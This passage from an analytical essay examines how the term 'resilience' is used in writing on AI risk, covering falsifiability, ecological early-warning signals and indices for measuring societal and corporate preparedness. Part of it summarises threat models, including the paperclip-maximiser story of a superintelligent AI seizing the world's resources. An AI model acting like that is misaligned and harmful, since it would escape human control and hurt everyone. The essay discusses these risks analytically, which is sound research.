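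The questions from Carpenter and colleagues not only label this disagreement but can change which defence looks better. Suppose one tailored message in a hundred succeeds. An attacker who writes a hundred by hand gets one password on average, and the divided network keeps the hospital open. If AI lets the attacker write to 500 employees, the average rises to five. Five passwords scattered at random over ten departments would hit at least four departments about 80 per cent of the time, in which case the hospital would close for 20 days. Against this larger attack, the backups look better. Asking "for whom" can change the answer again. If the one stolen password belongs to the dialysis unit, the divided network keeps the hospital as a whole open, but dialysis patients wait 20 days, compared with four days with the backups.

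Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, fits neither meaning of resilience. It makes a successful attack less likely but does not widen the margin or speed up recovery. Carpenter and colleagues draw a similar distinction for lakes, where phosphorus in the surrounding soil both narrows the margin of the clear state and makes large pulses of pollution more likely. Bengio and colleagues sort all three measures by function, so a hospital manager could learn from their list what each one does, but not which to buy first.

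### Four AI texts

The same questions can separate the AI texts that use "resilience" carefully from those that do not. One text is a statement by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose pledge appeared among the funding figures for resilience. In that statement, *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba defines AI resilience as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI" so that society can gain the most from AI.

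| | Of what? | To what? | For whom? | Over what period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | "Societal systems" in the definition, particular functions in the measures | Named types of harm from AI | Societies in general | Before, during and after a shock, without dates |
| Kasirzadeh | The global system, chiefly its economic, political and military parts | An accumulation of AI harms, then a trigger | Humanity | Unspecified, with a scenario set in 2040 |
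| Zaremba | Public health, critical computer systems, human control of AI | Engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, misbehaving models | Everyone, with attention to poorly funded organisations and young people | The coming years |
| Ilcic and colleagues | Global governance, the "AI ecosystem", individual policies | Disruptions and crises of any kind | Everyone, especially marginalised communities | The long term |

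Bengio and colleagues' general definition of resilience leaves almost everything open, but they are specific about their measures, which matters more. They say what type of harm each measure addresses and what it is meant to do, so removing the word "resilience" from the list would not change any of the measures. They also note that a measure's value depends on the language, location and income of the community using it, which partly answers the question "resilience for whom?"

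Kasirzadeh's use of "resilience" only partly withstands the vagueness objection. She never defines the term, and she describes its loss both as thinner safety margins and as a weaker capacity for self-correction. Switching between these meanings could have undermined her argument, but it is consistent if "resilience" means the safety margin throughout. In her scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses leave society with so little slack that a cyberattack on power grids across three continents, which it might otherwise have survived, starts a collapse.

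The missing answers do affect one of her recommendations. She wants a network of oversight bodies to detect when accumulated harms are nearing a critical threshold, but she leaves others to set the thresholds. A regulator could not begin until someone had said which system has the threshold and what to count. She also proposes that people working on social harms and people working on existential risks share their methods. The missing answers do not affect this proposal, because it does not require a threshold.

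Zaremba's overall definition of resilience is too vague, because an approach to mitigating the risks of AI could include almost any work on AI safety. His individual programmes are more specific. The biology programme, for instance, aims for protection that works against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which is worth having whether or not it is called resilience. The programme on young people is harder to classify as resilience. It would fund research into how AI affects their learning and relationships, which may well be valuable, but Zaremba doesn't identify a system that is supposed to withstand anything.

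The loose definition does make it harder to add up the money going to resilience. Unlike Bengio and colleagues, Zaremba counts the safety of the models themselves as part of resilience. The Foundation's $25 billion also covers work on curing diseases. A total for societal resilience that included the whole pledge would therefore include some medical research and some work on the models themselves. The resilience programme was finalising a little over $130 million in grants to organisations.

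Ilcic and colleagues fail the test, and this could reverse a conclusion. They recommend spreading decisions over many overlapping institutions, with enough redundancy to keep the system working if one part fails. By that standard, the American patchwork of state and sector rules might be more resilient than a single European law, since a mistake in the European law would apply in every member state. If resilience means a coherent response to a shared problem, the European law is more resilient. Ilcic and colleagues could answer that overlapping institutions need coordination, which the American patchwork lacks. They would then have to say how much redundancy they would give up for coordination, and which kind of crisis they had in mind.

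## Can a claim that AI erodes resilience be shown false?

An author can define resilience precisely and still make claims that no observation could contradict. Suppose a power company keeps running through a cyberattack, and an analyst credits the company's resilience. If the company had shut down, the same analyst would have said it had lost its resilience, so neither outcome could show the explanation to be false.

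### The objection

Critics can turn this complaint into an argument:

1. Resilience theorists explain a system's survival by its resilience, and its collapse by a loss of resilience.
2. After any shock, a system has either survived or collapsed.
3. So the theory has an explanation for whatever happens.
4. A theory that can explain whatever happens gives no reason to expect one outcome rather than another.

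The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out. According to this argument, resilience theory rules out nothing.

The first premise is a problem only when the sole evidence of resilience is that the system survived. Saying that a bridge stood because it was strong enough to stand explains nothing. But if an engineer calculates from the steel that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, the calculation could turn out to be wrong. The lake equation also gives predictions that could be wrong. At h = −0.3 the clear state is 0.79 and the threshold is 0.34, so the lake should recover if a storm lowers x by 0.4 and turn murky if a storm lowers it by 0.5. If a real lake recovered from the larger storm, the equation or the estimate of h would be wrong for that lake.

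The claim that AI is eroding society's resilience is harder to test, because nobody has measured the margin that is supposed to be shrinking. If society comes through a crisis, a defender can say that the margin has shrunk but not vanished. If no crisis comes, the defender can say that the trigger has not arrived yet. Someone who can give one of these replies after any outcome has not made a prediction, though either reply could be correct, since a lake can lose more than half its margin while the water stays almost as clear as before.

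### Looking for thresholds in field data

Ecologists have tested a narrower claim, that ecosystems commonly have thresholds, and their dispute over it was long and sometimes bitter. Researchers from both sides reviewed the dispute together in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022). One of them had led a synthesis that found little evidence of thresholds, while others worked at the Stockholm Resilience Centre.

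The synthesis combined 36 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies of the same question. Together they contained about 4,600 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as fertiliser, warming, fishing and changes in land use. Most measurements compared a disturbed site with an undisturbed one, so the team could order the responses by the strength of the pressure. If thresholds were common, more sites should have crossed one as the pressure rose, making the responses more spread out and perhaps splitting them into two groups, one for each regime.

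Ecosystems did respond to pressure, and their responses changed with its strength in 23 of the 36 meta-analyses. But the spread of responses changed significantly in only eight, and the pattern suggested a new kind of response beyond a threshold in only three of those. The three concerned the effects of land-use change on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on soil microbes. None of the 36 showed two separate groups of responses.

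This result is weaker evidence against thresholds than it first appears. When the team ran the same tests on simulated data that did contain thresholds, a moderate amount of random variation often hid them. Resilience researchers also replied that pooling many sites blurs thresholds that differ from site to site, and that the evidence for shifts in particular ecosystems still stands. The team's main conclusion was that thresholds are a poor basis for deciding how much pollution or fishing to allow if nobody can detect them in the data.

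Another reply is that the experiments were too short. *Special feature*, an introduction to a set of papers on long-term ecological records, points to sediments that show ecosystems reorganising repeatedly in the past. Those records are evidence, but the synthesis team had anticipated this kind of reply. They noted that if researchers can always explain the failure to find a threshold by saying they didn't wait long enough, nobody can test for thresholds.

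Norberg and colleagues distinguish demonstrating a theory, which means counting the cases that fit it (n), from investigating it, which means finding the proportion of all relevant cases that fit (p = n/N). Ten lakes with thresholds demonstrate that thresholds exist, but if researchers examined 200 lakes to find those ten, a manager should not assume that the next lake has one. Journals prefer clear positive cases, which pushes ecologists towards demonstration. One counterexample rarely refutes an ecological theory, because the theory may still hold elsewhere. Nobody knows N for societies under pressure from AI, and no one has yet demonstrated a single case in which AI eroded a society's resilience.

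The adaptive cycle is harder to test than thresholds. An analyst who can choose where growth ends and conservation begins can fit the cycle's four phases to almost any history. The cycle also implies that resilience falls before a collapse, but MathisonSlee and colleagues cite a study in which this did not always happen. Defenders can reply that the cycle was only ever a metaphor, but then they cannot use it to predict a collapse.

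### Warning signs and the prosecutor's fallacy

Resilience theory makes one prediction that researchers can check before a system collapses. As a system nears a threshold, it should recover more slowly from small disturbances, like the lake when h falls. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. A system that recovers slowly drifts further from its usual state, so its variance rises. Its autocorrelation also rises, meaning that each measurement resembles the one before it more closely.

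Many researchers tested these signals on historical collapses, such as sudden changes in past climates. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argued that this can produce false confirmation. They compared it to a California trial in which a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968. In a city of millions, several innocent people might match, so a match did not make the defendant's innocence as unlikely as the figure suggested.

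The same mistake can arise with lakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a threshold, and a warning signal appears in 18 of those 20 and in 98 of the other 980. A researcher who studies only the lakes that later collapsed finds the signal in 90 per cent of them. But when a manager sees the signal in a lake today, the chance that the lake is approaching a threshold is only about 16 per cent, because only 18 of the 116 lakes with the signal are.

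Boettiger and Hastings also showed that collapse by chance can create the signal. They simulated a population that returns to a steady size unless it falls below a threshold, after which it dies out. They kept every condition constant, so the population was not losing resilience. In 266 runs it still collapsed after an unlucky series of deaths. Variance and autocorrelation rose before these collapses more often than in a random sample of runs. A population that crosses the threshold by chance usually has to fall quickly, before it can recover, and a rapid fall raises both statistics.

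Someone who looked only at the 266 collapses could therefore conclude that resilience had been declining when it had not changed. The same doubt applies to Holling's trout and herring, which he chose because they had collapsed. A stricter method, which tested for the specific pattern of a system approaching a threshold, raised no false alarms in the 266 runs, although Boettiger and Hastings did not claim that it was immune to the problem.

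Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that the usual signals can also be absent before a collapse, even in fairly simple ecological models. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signals even though they have no critical transition to approach. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, a companion to their paper on the prosecutor's fallacy, add that users of these signals easily overlook the underlying assumption that the system has the right kind of threshold.

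It is hard to tell which claim a failed prediction refutes. If recovery does not slow down, a defender can keep the claim about resilience and drop the assumption about the type of threshold. Boerlijst and colleagues say that researchers need detailed knowledge of a system's mathematics to know whether a signal should appear, and that they often gain this knowledge only after the system collapses.

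### Shifts that ecologists caused on purpose

The best reply to the falsifiability objection comes from experiments in which ecologists pushed a system towards a shift and predicted what they would see on the way. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) describe gradually adding top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, while monitoring a neighbouring lake they left alone. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

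The theory's prediction would have failed if no signal had appeared, or if the signal had been just as strong in the undisturbed lake. The team chose which lake to disturb before collecting the data, so it did not select a collapse after the fact. Boettiger and Hastings themselves recommend experiments, including whole-lake ones, as the way to avoid the prosecutor's fallacy. However, this experiment altered only one lake, so the sample is small.

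A later experiment at the same research site tested a different shift. *Time scale of resilience loss* describes how researchers fertilised Peter Lake, in Michigan, in 2015 to cause an algal bloom. They took readings every five minutes from May to September in both Peter Lake and neighbouring Paul Lake. The two were basins of one lake until an earthen dyke divided them, so the comparison was unusually close. Few places offer that much control or data. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* reports Carpenter's view that the predator experiment validated the warning system, but also that the system works only with intense and continuous monitoring.

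The signals have a weaker record outside such experiments. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded, in the words of their title, that *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports finding no signals in two threatened bird populations. It also points out that a manager, unlike a researcher looking back at a simulation, does not know whether the population is about to crash. The missing signal could mean that the birds were safe or that the method had missed the danger.

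Evidence can count against a claim about a threshold in a human system, provided that the claim's author has said what the data should look like. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial market crashes, found that variability rose before every known crash, but also rose strongly seven times without a crash following. The markets did not show slower recovery before the crashes, which the study presents as evidence that the crashes were not critical transitions.

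### The accumulative hypothesis in full

Among the AI analyses, Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is the most vulnerable to the objection, because it concerns the whole world and a collapse that could happen only once. Kasirzadeh describes disruptions that need not be severe individually but together slowly wear down the resilience of the whole system, until one further event causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover.

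She contrasts this with what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes human extinction or permanent decline in one abrupt event. The standard illustration is an AI that someone tells to make paperclips, and that takes over the world's resources in order to make more of them. Kasirzadeh finds three differences:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disturbance | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each doing local damage |
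| How it spreads | Rapidly, to nearly every part of society | Along particular links between sectors |
| How the catastrophe develops | Accelerates at once, with nothing to correct it | Builds up as harms interact and self-correction weakens |

She illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, and people can no longer tell real evidence from fake. Hackers use household devices to attack power grids and communications, and small laboratories use AI to make more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves.

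Automation has meanwhile eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Political resistance has prevented a universal basic income from making up for the losses, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China.

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, which leads to riots. Disinformation that had circulated for years turns groups against each other and hampers efforts to restore order. Small errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

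Kasirzadeh says the scenario is illustrative and its dates and percentages are not forecasts. It shows how the harms could combine, but not that the combination would do more damage than a cyberattack of that size alone. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society. To support the claim about resilience, the scenario would need a comparison in which the same attack hits a 2040 society without the accumulated harms and that society recovers.

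### Her replies to two objections

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity going extinct or losing its future. She replies that no past civilisation was as tightly connected as the modern world, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that they become unrecoverable, because the world recovered from it and the same connections also carry aid.

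The other objection is that the hypothesis may be useless for assessing risk if it involves so many small interacting harms that nobody can track them. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is "a key advantage", because a model that includes the links between sectors is more realistic and can guide what to monitor.

She is right that a simple model can mislead. The paperclip story, for example, leaves out most of the institutions that would respond to such an AI. But a more realistic hypothesis isn't necessarily easier to test, and adding more interacting parts can make contrary evidence easier to explain away. If job losses rise and trust does not fall, a defender of the hypothesis can say that another link in the network compensated for the job losses.

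Her diagram of the accumulative path raises a similar problem. It shows the severity of disruption zigzagging upwards over a time axis with no units. The dips represent local recoveries, so a good year or decade would not count against the hypothesis.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges much of this. She leaves the value of the critical threshold to other work, and lists validated models and early warning signals among the open problems. She suggests developing the hypothesis further with computer simulations. These could show whether it is consistent and which links matter most, but a simulation that assumes a threshold will produce one. She also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, and nobody can test the decisive hypothesis by waiting for a catastrophe either. But the accumulative hypothesis has an advantage in testing,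 because it implies that something is already changing in the years before the collapse.

### How other scholars have responded

Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to question the hope that a serious accident would frighten people into banning dangerous AI in time. Her model is a financial crisis in which banks held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system still withstood outside shocks until reserves became too low.

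Vredenburgh's example supports the reply that a system can look healthy while its margin shrinks. It also shows how to keep that reply from becoming an excuse for untestable claims, because bank reserves are visible in the accounts before a crisis. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how a bank's finances would fare under a sudden shock. Vredenburgh says researchers still need to develop comparable measures of how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

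Bales (2025) offers a related model in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* and calls it complementary to Kasirzadeh's. He divides it into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and the combined damage will amount to or lead to an existential catastrophe. Separating them helps because evidence could support the first claim and undermine the second.

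Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to explore, much as NASA studies ways a mission might fail without showing that it will. He deliberately leaves out ways things might go well, such as AI helping defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. This is a reasonable way to search for dangers, and the falsifiability objection has little force against it because he is not predicting an outcome. But it would be a poor way to find out whether AI is eroding resilience now, since that depends on the benefits as well as the harms.

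*Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) applies the same ideas to science as an institution. Sobkowicz argues that growing numbers of researchers and papers can hide a slow loss of reliability, originality and public trust, which might end in sudden collapse. This argument is open to the objection that it cannot be shown false, because apparent success no longer counts as evidence of health. The objection applies less strongly here because Sobkowicz does not claim to know whether science is near a tipping point. He says suitable warning indicators do not exist yet, and researchers must build and validate them before anyone relies on them.

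### A version that could fail

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis becomes easier to test when its parts are separate:

| Part of the hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI harms interact | Two harms together do more damage than the sum of each alone | Combined damage no greater than the sum, across many cases |
| Self-correction weakens | Recovery from shocks of equal size slows as AI use grows | Recovery that stays as fast, or gets faster |
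| There is a critical threshold | Past some point, removing the harms does not restore the earlier state | Conditions that improve in step as the harms are removed |
| A trigger causes unrecoverable collapse | A collapse with no return | No direct test before the event |

The last part can't be usefully tested, but it depends on the earlier ones. If self-correction is not weakening, there is much less reason to expect a modest trigger to end civilisation.

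Electricity supply can illustrate how to test whether self-correction is weakening. Suppose, using invented figures, that the number of customers without power halves every four hours after a fault. The recovery rate is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the halving time, or about 0.17 per hour. A defender of the hypothesis might predict that by 2030 the halving time will rise to six hours at companies that rely heavily on AI, lowering the rate to about 0.12 per hour, but stay near four hours at similar companies that use little AI. The comparison is needed because ageing equipment or worse storms could slow repairs everywhere.

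The test is misleading unless the shocks are of equal size. If the number of customers without power halves every four hours, it takes 12 hours to fall from 8,000 to 1,000 and 24 hours to fall from 64,000 to 1,000. The second outage lasts twice as long even though the system recovers at the same rate. A record-long outage may therefore be due only to a large fault.

The prediction would be false if the halving time stayed at four hours in both groups of companies and the records covered enough faults to reveal a rise to six. Other claims about resilience could still be true, since AI might speed up ordinary repairs while making a rare, total failure more likely. Anyone who believes this needs to predict in advance that a different variable, such as spare generating capacity, will shrink. Switching to that variable only after the prediction about recovery has failed would bring back the original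 objection.

### A week of outages

A cluster of failures can easily seem to confirm a loss of resilience. For example, outages might hit an email service, a large bank, a phone company and a tax office in the same week that a network fault grounds a country's flights for a day. Investigators might find no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

Someone who already believed the accumulative hypothesis could see the week as a sign of growing fragility, and the return of normal service as one of the local recoveries in Kasirzadeh's diagram, while a sceptic could see five unrelated faults. People would notice the week because so much went wrong in it, which is the same kind of selection that Boettiger and Hastings warned about. If large outages struck independently at an illustrative average rate of one a week, five or more would occur in only about one week in 270, but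 the chance of at least one such week in ten years would be about 85 per cent.

AI might still contribute indirectly. If it helped people find software flaws faster, organisations might rush out fixes, which can themselves cause failures. But that would explain an increase in shocks, not a weaker ability to recover from them. The fixes might also prevent later attacks, so the same work could cause outages now and widen the safety margin.

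The length of the flight grounding alone cannot show whether recovery was slow or the fault was large, though at a whole day it might look most like the predicted slowdown. To test the claim, the country's aviation agency would need several years of records of each fault's size and recovery time, including small faults that never made the news. It would also need to know when the systems involved began using AI. If recovery from faults of equal size had not slowed as AI use grew, that would count against the claim for air traffic, however bad that one week was.

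## Can resilience to AI be measured before a shock?

Records of outages and recovery times exist only after something has gone wrong. But a government deciding how much to spend on protection against AI, or a developer deciding where to release a model, wants to know beforehand how resilient a country is. The usual approach is to measure things that should make a country resilient, such as hospital beds or trained security staff, and treat them as signs of how well it would cope.

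### From a concept to a score

Milan Gandhi, Peter Cihon and two co-authors applied this approach to AI in the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. An analyst first defines the outcome of interest and the underlying qualities that should produce it. Nobody can observe those qualities directly, so the analyst then chooses indicators that people can count or rate instead. The data can come from official statistics, questionnaires or both, and the result can be a number or a label such as "high readiness".

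The framework has three such qualities. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that leave a society open to harm. Coping capacity is what a society can use to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk or prepare for it over the longer term, and for now it also includes transformation. The prototype has indicators for two kinds of attack that AI could make easier:

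| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online, share of businesses attacked | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Number of security professionals, how widely organisations install security fixes | Stockpiles of medicines, training for emergency crews |
| Adaptive capacity | Supply of future specialists, security standards | Screening of DNA orders, long-term emergency planning |

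Some indicators are only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. The proxy for security professionals is the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but most programmers do not work in security. The categories also overlap. Hospital beds count towards vulnerability, though a country needs them most right after an attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm a society would suffer if it did not respond at all, which would have removed the overlap, but decided this would be too hard to measure. They also left out the risk of losing control of AI systems because they thought the available definitions were too undeveloped to support indicators.

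### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the prototype on Australia, using public data. They had trouble finding recent figures, and they found no cybersecurity index that published its component scores in a useful form. For biological risks, they relied heavily on the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for epidemics and supplied about ten of their entries. For one entry, they used the B minus that Claude, an AI model, gave after comparing Australia's plans with a NATO standard.

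The figures often conflicted. Australia ranked fifth in the world for healthcare capacity on the Global Health Security Index, but it had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia was also in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, yet only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

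The main difficulty was that Gandhi and colleagues had no baseline. They had not defined how much resilience would be enough, and they had no comparable figures for other countries, so they did not calculate an overall score. They concluded only that Australia might improve in certain areas, including medical stockpiles, DNA order screening and government computer security.

Comparing countries with each other would provide a baseline, but a misleading one for some purposes. Many indices rescale each indicator so that the lowest country in the sample gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If every country lost half its hospital beds, the scores would stay the same. Such an index could not detect AI eroding resilience everywhere at once, which is what Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis predicts. Analysts would need a fixed standard to detect that, such as the number of hours a hospital can run without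 its computers.

### How two weights can reverse a ranking

Even with good data, anyone calculating an overall score has to decide how much weight to give each part. The scores below are for three invented countries. Higher is better, so a high score in the first column means low vulnerability. The weights are in the same order as the score columns.

| | Low vulnerability | Coping capacity | Adaptive capacity | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
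|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70 | 80 | 45 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Country B | 60 | 65 | 65 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Country C | 55 | 50 | 85 | 61.5 | 68.5 |

Swapping two weights moves Country A from first place to last, although the countries themselves have not changed. If the weight on vulnerability stays at 0.2, Country A scores higher than Country C only when coping capacity is weighted above about 0.41. Equal weights are also a choice, even if they look neutral. They put Country A first with 65 and leave the other two tied at 63.3.

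If one country scores higher than another on every part of an index, no set of positive weights can reverse their order. Where the order does depend on the weights, an analyst can report the range of weights over which it holds. However, *A comparative analysis of disaster risk vulnerability and resilience composite indicators* found that only 19 per cent of the methods it reviewed included any sensitivity or uncertainty analysis.

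Adding scores together also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Under the first set of weights, a country that loses ten points of coping capacity can restore its total score by gaining about 17 points of adaptive capacity. But a country with no antibiotics in stock can't treat patients who need them next week, however good its ten-year plan is. Evidence from past shocks could show which weights are reasonable, but there is hardly any such evidence for AI.

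### Scoring what a company contributes

Simons and colleagues devised 16 indicators for the company version of the framework, which appeared in August 2026. All of them concern AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Four indicators of vulnerability cover how widely a company deploys agents, how much the agents may do without approval, whether the company describes them as if they were employees, and which uses it rules out. Four indicators of coping capacity cover stopping an agent quickly, keeping records of what it did, sending risky decisions to a person and repairing any harm. The other eight, for adaptive capacity, include testing by outsiders, public disclosure of incidents and defensive tools that other organisations can use.

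Most of the indicators came from a list of recommended practices for managing the risks of AI agents. When Simons and colleagues sorted that list into the framework's categories, they found too little on vulnerability and transformation, so they added indicators for how widely a company deploys agents and for the defensive tools it provides. The concept of resilience therefore helped them find gaps in an ordinary list of risk controls.

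They applied the indicators to Microsoft, searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant passages. Coverage was strong where resilience overlapped with products Microsoft sells, such as tools for giving each agent a verifiable identity, but weaker where a commitment might cost the company money. They found no promise of an emergency shutdown and little about compensating people harmed by agents. The documents also described plans to spread increasingly autonomous "digital workers" through other businesses, plans that, under the framework, count as adding to society's vulnerability.

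Simons and colleagues did not give Microsoft a score, and one based simply on counting passages would be misleading. Risk thresholds had the most passages of any indicator (25), but when a model reaches the "critical" level, Microsoft's policy requires further review and safeguards rather than forbidding release. Another 15 passages concerned "remediation", which mostly meant fixing software. A company could raise its count by publishing more documents without making anyone safer. Simons and colleagues also could not check whether Microsoft had put its stated measures into practice.

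Their warning that resilience could become an "empty buzzword" is partly about companies. They point out that policy scholars use the term to support quite different theories, and that technology firms use it to promote their philanthropy and argue against regulation. Specific indicators offer some protection if different people would apply them in the same way, which is uncertain. Simons and colleagues wrote that the Microsoft documents did not discuss rapid intervention, yet under that indicator they listed a tool that detects and stops risky actions by agents. They recommend checking whether independent coders agree, and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents.

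### Disaster indices and actual disasters

No one has yet run such a check for AI, where most resilience measures remain untested, but researchers have run one for natural disasters. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2016) compared five well-known American indices with what happened in ten south-eastern states between 2000 and 2012. The data covered more than 67,000 cases of a disaster striking a county, with over $170 billion in property losses and 3,394 deaths.

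A county can suffer heavy losses because it has more valuable property or because it gets worse storms. In their main test, which looked at property losses, Bakkensen and colleagues therefore controlled for the value of the property exposed, the strength of each event and how often disasters struck the county. If an index works, the counties it rates as more resilient should lose less after these controls.

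Four of the five indices passed this test for property damage, three for deaths, and two for the number of official disaster declarations. The Baseline Resilience Index for Communities, a widely cited index with 36 components, failed the damage test, since counties with higher scores had larger losses. Its scores agreed closely with those of an index that passed the damage test, across the counties both covered, so agreement between indices is weak evidence that either is right.

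The indices also disagreed about whether Mobile County in Alabama and Hillsborough County in Florida (which contains Tampa) were more resilient than their neighbours, less resilient or about the same. All five gave equal weight to their components, or groups of components, so the disagreement came from what they measured and how they scaled and combined it.

Passing the test does not show that an index can forecast. One of the successful indices used data from 2009 and 2010, while the losses went back to 2000, so some of the disasters it "predicted" had already happened and could have affected its scores. Bakkensen and colleagues did not test how quickly counties recovered, which matters more than initial damage if resilience means engineering resilience.

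### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index had a fairer test, because its first edition appeared in October 2019, just before the pandemic. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, on their health systems, on how well they follow international norms, and on their "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality and infrastructure.

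Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, confirmed that among the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, those the index rated as better prepared at first had higher death rates. The correlation was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By the end of 2020 it had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-prepared countries had lower death rates, as the index's designers would have hoped. Depending on its end date, a test of the index could therefore have found that higher scores went with more deaths, fewer deaths, or neither.

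Poor counting is another possible explanation. A country with good laboratories and records finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, so preparation can raise its reported toll. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and the disease killed older people at much higher rates.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They took each country's excess deaths, the number above what would normally be expected, and divided them by the deaths it would have had if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A country with 1,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 2,000, gets a ratio of 0.5. The correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before the age correction and −0.39 after it.

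That seems to support the index, but the result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They note that those two sources rely more heavily on reported deaths. But the institute's figures come partly from a model, whose assumptions could have helped produce the relationship. Two of the co-authors had also written the 2021 edition of the index, which is another reason to want an independent test.

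*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used estimates from the same institute and adjusted for more background conditions, including income and obesity. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or deaths per infection in 177 countries. Burundi and the Dominican Republic scored low on preparedness and still kept both rates low. Trust was a better predictor, and if the association is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level might have prevented about 40 per cent of infections. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that the indices miss the effects of poor leadership and dysfunctional politics.

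For example, the United States had the highest score on the index, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries studied by Ledesma and colleagues had lower death ratios. American states followed different policies, and officials gave mixed messages. Preparedness scores also predicted deaths poorly within the country. Boyce (2023) found in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* that at first, states with higher scores reported more COVID-19 deaths, and only one later association was in the expected direction.

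Wealth may account for much of what remains. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but within advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was no longer statistically significant in most years. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, so this does not prove that preparation is useless, but it suggests that the overall score mostly reflects how rich and well governed a country is, which a government could have learned without the index.

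The index components used in the Australian trial differ greatly in how well they tracked deaths. Australia had perfect scores for real-time disease surveillance and for its number of epidemiologists, but neither indicator had a statistically significant correlation with the death ratio in the data from Ledesma and colleagues. Political and security risk, on which Australia ranked 31st, had a correlation of −0.57. Australia went on to have one of the lowest death ratios among rich countries, but the capacities that earned it perfect scores may have contributed little to that result.

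Bollyky and colleagues accept a further reply from the index's defenders, that it was designed to help governments find gaps and not to predict deaths in a particular pandemic. This is a good defence of using the index as a checklist, since a country without a stock of protective equipment should probably buy some, whatever its overall score. But Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that a developer might worry less about a model's hacking abilities in a country with strong cyber defences, and might adjust the model's safeguards to match. That developer would be using a resilience assessment to predict harm, and so would need evidence that it can. An attacker in the well-defended country might also choose victims elsewhere.

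### Back to vagueness and falsifiability

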